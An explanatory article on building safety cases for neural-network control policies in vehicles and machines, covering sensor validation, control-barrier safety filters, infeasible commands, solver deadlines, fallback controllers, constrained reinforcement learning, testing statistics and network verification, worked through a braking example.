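# Safety cases for learned control policies: sensor validation, infeasible actions, solver deadlines and fallback controllers

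## What is a safety case, and where does a learned policy fit in it?

A learned control policy is a neural network that sends commands to a physical machine such as a car, an aircraft or a cooling plant. Before such a machine runs near people, its makers generally have to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for the job. Engineers call this argument a safety case. They developed the practice decades before today's neural networks, for controllers whose rules a reviewer could read. A neural network has no such rules, so its safety case relies heavily on the equipment around it: sensor checks, a filter that corrects commands, a timer, and a simpler controller that can take over.

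### The control loop and the learned part of it

Control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the machine, which control engineers call the plant, and its surroundings. An estimator turns the measurements into a state, such as a speed and a distance to the nearest obstacle. The policy maps that state to a command, and the actuators (brakes, motors, valves) carry it out. The plant responds, and the sensors measure again.

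*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) splits the controller in this loop into two parts. A primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, issues a desired command, and an assurance mechanism passes that command through or alters it. The mechanism works the same way whether the primary controller is a human pilot, a conventional algorithm or a neural network.

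A learned policy gets its behaviour from training. For a conventional braking controller, an engineer writes a formula for the distance at which braking starts, and a colleague can check it. For a learned controller, the engineer chooses a network and a training objective, and an optimisation procedure sets the network's weights from recorded data or by trial and error. Nobody writes the braking rule, so there is no line of code to compare with the requirement. Testing can only partly replace that check. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

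### Hazards, safe states and the case itself

STFC's *SC40 Glossary*, part of a British research council's safety code, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A moving vehicle is a hazard, and a hazardous situation arises when a person or an object is exposed to it.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a safety function roughly as one that prevents a hazard from starting, or detects its onset and brings the equipment to a safe state. In process plants, according to HSE's *Functional safety*, sensors and logic detect the dangerous condition and a final element such as a valve moves to remove it. For a road vehicle, the safe state is usually standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Hobbs and colleagues describe fallback plans that end in a loiter circle for these aircraft and a safe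 orbit for spacecraft.

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-056 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. (ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance, reproduces the full wording.) The limit to a particular use and setting matters a good deal for learned policies, because a case for a dry test track does not support using the same vehicle on a wet motorway, even if the network's weights are identical.

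A safety case has four parts. Claims are statements about the system that can be true or false. Arguments connect a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. Evidence (test logs, proofs, timing measurements) supports the claims at the bottom. Assumptions are statements accepted without support.

### A braking example

An invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

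$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 12.5 \text{ m}$$

A neural network chooses the braking command every 50 ms, and in that time the vehicle covers half a metre.

If the vehicle is 10 m from the obstacle and still moving at 10 m/s, a collision is already certain, although the vehicle hasn't hit anything yet. Even with the brakes fully on, it would reach the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. They call the states that currently break no limit the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep respecting the limit for all time. In the braking example, the constraint set is every distance above zero, and the largest possible safe set is every combination of distance and speed with $8d \ge v^2$. A monitor that checks only for contact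 with the obstacle would raise its alarm too late to prevent the collision.

The example raises four questions:

1. Is the distance reading right? If the sensor reports 14 m and the truth is 12 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 2 m/s even if it brakes fully at once.
2. Does a safe command exist? At 12.5 m exactly one does, full braking. Any closer, and there is none.
3. Does the command arrive in time? Each missed 50 ms period costs half a metre.
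4. What acts if the answer to any of these is no?

### A small claim tree

Safety cases are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering community, maintains the definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning step that links a goal to its sub-goals is a "strategy", and a pointer to evidence is a "solution". Context and assumptions are drawn to the side. Loops are forbidden because they could let a claim support itself.

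In words, a tree for the braking example could look like this:

- Goal G1: the vehicle does not hit a fixed obstacle in its path.
  - Context C1: straight, dry road; speed at most 10 m/s.
  - Assumption A1: the brakes deliver 4 m/s² whenever a controller demands it.
  - Strategy S1: argue over each way in which the braking command could be wrong, missing or late.
    - Goal G2: the estimated distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.5 m. Solution: test records against a surveyed track.
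    - Goal G3: the vehicle never enters a state from which full braking, started one period late, would fail to stop it. Solution: a proof about the safety filter.
    - Goal G4: a command reaches the brakes within 50 ms of the measurement. Solution: a timing analysis of the software on its actual processor.
    - Goal G5: if a check behind G2, G3 or G4 fails, a fallback controller brakes while there is still room. Undeveloped.

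"Undeveloped" is a standard GSN status, drawn as a hollow diamond, for a goal deliberately left without support so far. The numbers in the tree also depend on each other. Together, an error of 0.5 m under G2 and 0.5 m of travel during the late period in G3 increase the distance at which braking must begin from 12.5 m to 13.5 m. If the sensor team later relaxes its figure to 2 m, the filter team's proof is out of date.

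SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true, and its guidance recommends that reviewers look for counter-arguments. In the tree above, a reviewer would probably start with A1. In GSN, an assumption applies to everything beneath the goal it qualifies, so if the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 16.7 m and neither G3 nor G5 holds.

### The layers, in the order a command meets them

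Suppose the vehicle is 13.7 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the network is about to command coasting.

Sensor checks come first, since everything downstream uses the distance. A check might compare radar with camera, or test whether the reading has shrunk by about half a metre since the last period. Its contribution to the case is a bound on the error. In return it assumes that the two sources do not go wrong together. There is also a hard limit on what later layers can do with poor sensing, which Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, state as an inequality:

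$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}$ is the risk that a gate's list of permitted commands contains an unsafe one, $1-\beta$ is the usefulness required of the gate, and $\delta$ measures how well the observations separate two situations that call for different safe decisions. For example, a vehicle must brake for an obstacle at 12.5 m but may coast if the obstacle is at 30 m. If fog makes the readings identical in both cases, $\delta$ is zero, and a gate that wrongly permits coasting 1% of the time in the near case can permit it at most 1% of the time in the far case, however it is designed.

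The policy comes second, and proposes to coast. Its job is to get the vehicle to its destination smoothly and on time, and in the simplest version of the argument it contributes nothing to G1. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, so that the network proposes actions but its authority to move the machine depends on the monitoring around it.

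The safety filter comes third. Coasting for one period would leave 13.2 m, less than the 13.5 m that the margins require, so the filter adds just enough braking to restore the margins. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) breaks a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy known to keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. The filter contributes the claim that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. This claim depends on the assumptions that the vehicle did start in the set, that the estimated state is within its error bound, that the brakes match the model, and that the filter's computation finishes in time.

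Terminology varies, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves "shield" for a component that rejects or replaces an unsafe command, "safety filter" for one that changes the command as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" for monitoring the controller and switching to a trusted backup.

The deadline monitor is a timer, preferably on separate hardware. It detects late commands but depends on another component being ready to respond. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give a hypothetical case in which a camera firmware update leaves a robot's task success at 96% but raises its 99th-percentile loop time from 72 ms to 128 ms, against a deadline of 100 ms. Average performance does not reveal the problem. They recommend that a timing violation should stop the learned controller from commanding the actuators, unless an independent channel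 still enforces the physical limit.

The fallback controller is the fifth layer. In the example, its only behaviour is full braking, and it can be crude because it does not need to match the network's driving. It assumes that the earlier layers hand over control while at least the stopping distance remains, and that its own readings and brakes still work.

The physical interlock comes last. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* describes an interlock as preventing a control action that could start a hazard, whereas a trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and acts to bring it back. Here the interlock could be a relay that cuts power to the drive motor while the fallback controller holds the brakes. Its great merit is that relying on it requires very few assumptions about the software. However, it only prevents acceleration into the obstacle, so stopping still depends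 on the brakes.

### How much of the case still rests on the network

This arrangement is attractive because engineers can retrain the network without redoing the safety case. Wan and colleagues, in a paper that is still a draft, give three conditions for this. The network must have no route to the actuators except through the gate. The fallback must have its own proof. And the gate must certify a whole set of commands that contains no unsafe member, because checking proposals one by one becomes unreliable when the network may try again after a rejection. If each check wrongly admits an unsafe command 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the gate will admit at least one of ten unsafe proposals with probability 40%, and at least one of fifty with probability 92%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because many planners work by retrying.

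When those conditions hold, the chance of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the gate's risks at each step plus the residual risk of the design-time proof, regardless of which network is behind the gate. Small risks per step can still add up to a large bound. At one command every 50 ms, an hour has 72,000 steps, so a risk of one in a million per step contributes 7.2% to the hourly bound.

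Yang and colleagues suggest assessing a real design's progress by looking at the hazards that the risk assessment judged intolerable. They count the fraction that have a barrier which works without the learned policy, such as a safety-rated stop or an independent filter. If seven out of ten hazards have one, retraining the network may require revisiting the safety argument for the other three. They warn that the fraction does not measure remaining risk, since a barrier is only as dependable as the sensing and timing it relies on.

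Some safety cases rely much more on the network. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a GSN case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and language instructions. The case's main goals come from the system's functions, which include processing camera information properly and rejecting unsafe instructions. It also includes a goal that is not among those functions, accepting safe instructions, because the vehicle still has to reach its destination. Claims like these need evidence about the network itself, and that evidence may not hold for a new version of the network. Hobbs and colleagues favour the layered approach, but they present runtime assurance as a way to add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

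### Independence and common-cause failure

Stacking layers helps only if they can fail separately. Two layers are independent with respect to a hazard when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The probability that both fail is then the product of their individual failure probabilities. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains that this product is wrong for dependent failures. Suppose two layers each fail once in a thousand demands. If they are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often, and the test record of either layer alone would not reveal this.

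A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's functional-safety standard, distinguishes it from a cascading failure, in which one element fails and causes another to fail. In the document's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. When both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the check passes.

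The regulator HSE therefore wants control and safety functions kept independent wherever reasonably practicable, even where the safety function has a low integrity rating. The requirement is stronger in nuclear safety. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote the principle that the "independent effectiveness" of the levels of defence is a necessary element of defence in depth.

For learned controllers, the obvious shared cause of failure is the sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of a filter that uses the same corrupted camera stream as the planner. In the braking example, suppose that low sun hides the obstacle from the only camera. The network coasts, and the filter computes a large distance and changes nothing. The commands arrive on time, so the fallback controller never takes over. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, although four layers have behaved as designed.

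## Why is training a policy to respect cost limits not enough?

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if training could produce a policy that never issued a dangerous command. Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, aims at something close to that. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions with higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost signal, and trains the policy to keep the total cost within a limit.

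### Reward, cost and a budget

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a budget $d$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

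$J_r$ is the same sum with reward in place of cost. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over many episodes (complete runs) under the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. For the braking vehicle, the reward could be progress along the road, and the cost could be 1 for every 50 ms period in which the vehicle is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance.

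*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on expected total cost as the formulation researchers use most widely. Other formulations limit the probability of a violation or constrain every step.

### The multiplier as a price

Most training algorithms can't handle a constraint directly, so a common approach folds it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

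$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. For each action, estimate how much more reward it brought than the policy's average action in that state ($A_r$), and how much more cost ($A_c$).
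3. Make actions with a high $A_r - \lambda A_c$ more likely.
4. Update the price, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_c - d))$, where $\hat{J}_c$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose coasting for one more period gains 2 units of reward and adds 0.5 units of cost. At $\lambda = 1$, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the policy learns to coast. If the measured cost is 45 against a limit of 25, and $\eta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by $0.1 \times (45 - 25) = 2$ per round. After two such rounds, $\lambda$ is 5, the score is $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the policy learns to brake.

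The multiplier $\lambda$ responds late because it accumulates past errors. When the cost falls below 25, $\lambda$ is still high, and it comes down only after the policy has been too cautious for some time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle between constraint violations and over-conservative policies. One remedy, borrowed from control theory, sets $\lambda$ with a feedback controller that also responds to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost, though only in simulation so far. Without some such remedy, training may end in either half of the cycle, with a policy that violates the limit or one that is too cautious.

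### What an average permits

Even a perfectly trained policy satisfies only the constraint as written, which limits the average cost. Suppose the cost of a trip is the square of the speed at which the vehicle hits the obstacle, because impact energy grows with the square of speed, and the budget is 0.1 per trip. This example ignores discounting for now.

- Policy A nudges the obstacle at 0.3 m/s on every trip. Its average cost is 0.09.
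- Policy B stops cleanly on 999 trips and hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s on the thousandth. Its average cost is $90.25 / 1000$, also 0.09.

Both policies are within budget, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. It does still limit how often severe crashes happen. Since costs are never negative, an average of at most 0.1 per trip implies that a full-speed crash, with a cost of 100, happens on at most one trip in a thousand. To lower that limit to one in ten million, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.00001 and then find a way to measure an average that small.

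Discounting loosens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 50 ms control period, a collision 20 seconds into the trip counts less than 2% as much as an immediate one.

### Results on the benchmarks

Researchers compare training methods on shared sets of simulated tasks, such as Safety Gym (2019) and Safety-Gymnasium (2023). CRAX is a faster successor that runs the physics on graphics processors. Its eight tasks, at three levels of difficulty, include driving a point robot between goals scattered among hazards, walking a humanoid under a low ceiling, and walking a spider-like robot while it holds some of its legs off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven methods designed for safety, plus PPO, an ordinary method that ignores cost, for 500 million steps each. They repeated each run with ten random seeds and called a method safe on a task if its average cost per episode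 stayed below 25.

| Method | Safe, out of 24 task levels | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost (subtracts cost from reward) | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPO Sauté (shows the policy its remaining budget) | 6 | 1 |
| P3O (raises a penalty after violations) | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS (limits the size of each policy update) | 20 | 6 |
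| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 14 | 3 |

Constrained training clearly works in that PPO-Lagrangian met the cost budget on 23 of the 24 task levels, while plain PPO met it on three. But meeting the budget left PPO-Lagrangian with low rewards, and the methods with the highest rewards exceeded the budget on four to seven levels. "Safe" is also a weaker standard here than in a safety case. On a task where each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a policy can break the limit on 24 steps of every episode and still pass.

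Those results come from policies that receive clean numerical readings of their own state and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the policies small camera images instead, no method, including plain PPO, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, rewards fell and the budgets became harder to meet.

Violations during training are a separate problem, and a pressing one if the training happens on a real machine. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this problem to the critic, the network that predicts the future cost of an action. The critic's predictions are noisy, so an algorithm that looks for the lowest predicted cost tends to pick actions whose cost has been underestimated, and the policy visits dangerous states as a result. For example, if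 ten actions all have a true cost of 5 and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest prediction will be about 3.5 on average.

Gao and colleagues checked this on two established methods by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across several environments. Their remedy adds an extra cost near remembered unsafe states, and it reduced violations substantially with little loss of reward. This supports their explanation but does not quite prove it, because the extra cost would probably help an unbiased critic too. For a safety case, these findings make a critic's own prediction of low cost poor evidence of safety, even when the cost readings it learned from were right.

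*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for staying within a cost limit throughout training. It tests each new policy against many plausible models of the machine and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. The method needs a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy already known to be safe under every model within that bound. Even with these, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers the expected cost of an episode, so Policy B could still satisfy it.

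### A stunt driver outside its training conditions

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested how their controller, G-Maneuver, performs when conditions change. It executes a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives off forwards. The controller follows a schedule of five phases, with thresholds for switching between them, rather than using a network to pick a new command at every step. Language-model agents tuned this schedule over 100 iterations on dry asphalt from one starting condition. The tuning minimised a weighted sum of final heading error, collisions and jerk, which is roughly a Lagrangian with multipliers fixed by hand. The reported success rate under these conditions was 90.11%.

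The new tests consisted of 1,152 simulated trials, one for each combination of four types of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse-speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three follow-on times. To pass, the car had to turn to within 10° of a half-circle and have stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both conditions in 195 (16.9%).

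The fall from 90% to 17% overstates the effect of the road. The grid also varied the controller's switching thresholds, and six of the twelve threshold settings never passed. The best setting passed 56.2% of the time. Every trial that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road failed, probably because the suspension was still settling. Without those trials, the best setting passed 54 of 72, or 75%. Even on this most favorable reading, the failure rate rose from about one in ten to one in four. The fog result is hard to interpret because the car was already rolling at the start of those trials.

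The finding about scoring may matter more. The test software's built-in score was based on the heading at the end of the run and allowed an error of 25°. By that score, the best of the twelve threshold settings succeeded in 54.2% of trials, but it failed all 96 of its trials under the stricter test. The car typically stopped turning at about 158° and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had disengaged. A training signal can fail in the same way, because a cost signal that leaves out a hazard does not train the policy to avoid it.

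### How much testing can show

Could enough testing make up for this? Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean trials, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

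Each CRAX policy went through 128 evaluation episodes. If none had contained a violation, the tester could have claimed only that the violation rate was below about 2.3% per episode.

The same formula applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. A claim of at most $10^{-7}$ failures per hour needs about $3 \times 10^7$ failure-free hours, which is 3,400 years of continuous operation for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for a thousand vehicles. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about $4.7 \times 10^7$ hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the count to zero. The hours must also resemble future use, and a thousand vehicles on the same dry road provide much less evidence than the same mileage in varied conditions.

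Simulation can produce many hours of test data quickly, but the resulting claim would be about the simulator. CRAX reaches about a million steps per second on its fastest tasks, so if each step stood for 50 ms, it could log thirty million hours in 25 days. Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulator with two real J-turns. The total rotation in the real turns (179° and 171°) was close to the average of about 182° in accepted simulated trials, but the simulated car reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

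### Proving properties of the network itself

There are good reasons to prove the network safe instead of relying on statistics. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. For the braking vehicle, it could check that the network commands full braking at 10 m/s for every distance between 12.5 m and 13.5 m. A proof would cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

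The leading tools push the whole input set through the network layer by layer and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, the tool splits the problem, for instance into the cases where a particular neuron is on or off, and tries again. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with each such neuron, so fifty undecided neurons could mean $2^{50}$ subproblems, about a million billion.

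Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest whose largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The networks in its control benchmarks are mostly far smaller: 275 parameters in one on controller stability, 1,000 to 4,000 in one on safety certificates, and 13,000 in ACAS Xu, which deals with aircraft collision avoidance. This is partly because the control questions are harder. In an image task, the verifier typically checks whether a tiny change to one picture can alter its label, whereas a stability proof has to cover a whole region of states. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers, so an answer close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

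Proving a property of the network alone still doesn't show that the vehicle stops. To show that, the verifier has to follow the loop of network and plant through time, and its errors accumulate at each step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried this on 12 standard problems in *Closing the Loop*. The required property appears to be true in eight of them, and their tool, CLIPPER, certified six of the eight. It took half a second to certify one of these, a cruise-control problem with six state variables and 50 time steps. At the braking vehicle's 50 ms period, 50 steps are 2.5 seconds, just long enough for a full stop from 10 m/s. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five rival tools could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with four. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle".

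Designers can make verification easier by choosing a network with it in mind. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that won the 2026 contest, covers ways to train a controller together with a certificate that the tool can check. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that are exactly equivalent to Boolean circuits, so when a proof fails, an engineer can patch the responsible part of the circuit instead of retraining. Direct proof is already realistic for a small controller that reads a few clean state variables.

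Many engineers nevertheless constrain the network from outside. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues studied how a neural flight controller could meet US military airworthiness criteria. They judged direct verification too immature for near-term use and proposed verifying a safety filter instead, along with a simpler set of properties for the network and the aircraft. The tools have improved since, but engineers still have to redo a proof about the network every time they retrain it. For a camera-driven policy, the proof would also need a mathematical description of every image that contains an obstacle, which nobody has.

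A filter outside the policy still needs a model of the plant, as a closed-loop proof does. Rowanhill and colleagues note that their argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints express.

### Fewer calls on the other layers

Constrained training is still useful because it reduces how often the outer layers have to act. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of the driving task for two policies. Plain PPO drives through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO, trained with a cost budget, steers around most of the hazards and reaches 31. A filter placed behind PPO would override it constantly and probably lower its score, whereas a filter behind CRPO would intervene much less often.

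Outer safety layers also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose they have to intervene at most once per thousand hours, and fail in at most one intervention in ten thousand. If the two events are independent, the combined failure rate is at most $10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$ per hour. Supporting the policy's part of that claim takes about 3,000 hours of testing without an intervention, instead of thirty million without a failure, and proofs can support some of the rest. But the policy's intervention rate holds only in the conditions in which it was measured. If the same policy needs an intervention every hour on a wet road, the combined failure rate rises to $10^{-4}$ per hour, even if the outer layers are as reliable as before.

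## How does a safety filter choose a command, and when can it find none?

To correct a policy's commands, a safety filter needs a rule that turns "stay in the safe set" into a limit on the next command. The usual rule relies on a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the braking vehicle, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after a full stop at 4 m/s²:

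$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

### From a safe set to a limit on braking

As the vehicle approaches the obstacle, the distance $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed $v$ drops at the rate $u$, the braking deceleration. The margin $h$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v}{4}\,u$$

The filter needs a rule for how fast $h$ may fall. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 requires only that $h$ does not fall when it is zero. A filter with no other rule would let the policy reach the edge of the safe set before braking fully. Some earlier barrier methods instead never let $h$ fall. In the braking example, $\dot h \ge 0$ means $u \ge 4$, so the vehicle would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was.

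Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition between the two, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. The simplest version is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, with a constant gain $\gamma$. At a gain of 1 per second, $h$ can lose at most 63% of its value in any one second, and it never reaches zero. Substituting $\dot h$ gives a lower limit on braking:

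$$-v + \frac{v}{4}u \ge -h \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \ge 4\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right)$$

At 10 m/s and 22.5 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 10 and the limit is zero, so the policy does not have to brake. At the same speed, it must brake by at least 1 m/s² at 20 m, 3.4 m/s² at 14 m, and the full 4 m/s² at 12.5 m.

The gain sets how early the filter steps in. With a gain of 5 per second, the filter lets the vehicle coast until it is 14.5 m away, and the required braking then climbs from zero to 4 m/s² over the last two metres. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a higher gain as less restrictive but more myopic.

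### The nearest permitted command

For many machines, including this one, the rates of change of the state are linear in the command $u$ at any given moment. The barrier condition then takes the form $a^\top u \ge b$, where the filter computes $a$ and $b$ afresh from each new state. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{nom}}$:

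$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(u_i - u_{\text{nom},i})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u \ge b, \qquad u_{i,\min} \le u_i \le u_{i,\max}$$

This is a quadratic program (QP), because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The weights $w_i$ determine how the actuators share the correction. The braking example has one actuator, with $a = v/4$ and $b = v - h$. At 14 m, $a = 2.5$ and $b = 8.5$, so $u$ must be at least 3.4 m/s². The filter raises a policy command of 1 m/s² to 3.4 m/s² and leaves one of 3.8 m/s² unchanged.

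Ames and colleagues also put the driving task into the program. Their cruise control treats the safe distance as a hard constraint and the set speed as a soft one, with a penalty for missing it. If both were hard, the program would have no solution behind a slow car.

Their first design also exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking in simulation. It kept a headway of 1.8 seconds to the car in front but placed no limit on the force at the wheels. For example, a car doing 22 m/s at exactly the minimum headway behind a car doing 10 m/s would have to brake at $12/1.8 = 6.7$ m/s². Ames and colleagues then built the braking limit into the barrier itself, as the stopping-distance barrier above does.

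### When no command qualifies

Suppose the road is slippery and the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², but the filter still uses a limit of 4 m/s². At 14 m it requires 3.4 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver, so no feasible action exists.

The 4 appears in the barrier, as half of the 8, and in the QP, as the upper limit on $u$. If a wheel-slip monitor lowers the QP limit to 3 and nobody updates the barrier, the QP has no solution and the solver can report this. If neither number changes, the solver returns 3.4 and reports success, but the tyres deliver only 3, and $h$ falls at 2.5 m/s when the condition allows only 1.5.

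For one safety constraint and separate limits on each actuator, there is an exact test of whether the QP has a solution. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, state it as follows:

$$b \ \le\ \sum_i \max\left(a_i u_{i,\min},\ a_i u_{i,\max}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the most that all the actuators together can contribute to safety. Actuator $i$ contributes most at its upper limit if $a_i$ is positive and at its lower limit if $a_i$ is negative. Because each actuator's limits don't depend on the others' settings, all of them can be at their best settings at once. If the total is still less than $b$, no command satisfies the constraint. On the dry road at 14 m, the sum is $2.5 \times 4 = 10$, which covers the required 8.5, but on the slippery road it is 7.5, which is too small.

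The test matters in practice because a general-purpose solver can also fail on a problem that has a solution, and that failure can look the same as one caused by an infeasible problem. Autenrieb and colleagues ran 2,560 random problems. Their own method solved all 1,920 feasible ones and identified all 640 infeasible ones. A standard interior-point solver didn't report success on seven of the feasible problems, all of them close to the point where every actuator is at its limit. Two-thirds of the feasible problems were at or near that point by design, so seven in 1,920 is not an estimate of the failure rate in service. Failures there are still a concern, because that is when the machine needs its full actuator capacity.

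Rounding can also make it uncertain whether a feasible command exists. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore recommend three results for the test: verified feasible, verified infeasible and unresolved. The test uses the numbers the filter received, so it does not detect a wrong distance or braking limit.

### A command now, and none later

If the vehicle is instead 16 m from the obstacle on the same slippery road, the filter requires braking at 2.6 m/s², the tyres can deliver 3 m/s², and the QP has a solution. But even at 3 m/s² the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop, so a collision is already certain.

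| Distance at 10 m/s | $h$, computed with 4 m/s² | Braking required | Within the real limit of 3 m/s²? | Can the vehicle still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7.5 m | 1.0 m/s² | yes | yes |
| 16 m | 3.5 m | 2.6 m/s² | yes | no |
| 14 m | 1.5 m | 3.4 m/s² | no | no |

At this speed, the test passes between 15 m and 16.7 m even though the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If the policy keeps trying to coast from 16 m and the filter adds only the minimum braking, the required braking exceeds 3 m/s² after about half a second. By then the vehicle is 11.5 m from the obstacle at 8.6 m/s, and it will hit at about 2.4 m/s even under full braking. Full braking from the start would have reduced the impact speed to 2 m/s.

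The filter can also bring the vehicle to a state from which it can't stop in time. A vehicle that starts at 22.5 m has almost 6 m to spare, even on the slippery road. The filter is designed for braking at 4 m/s², so it brakes gently at first and leaves the harder braking for later. Every command satisfies the QP's constraints, but after 1.8 seconds the vehicle is moving at 6.4 m/s with 6.7 m left, about 10 cm less than it needs to stop.

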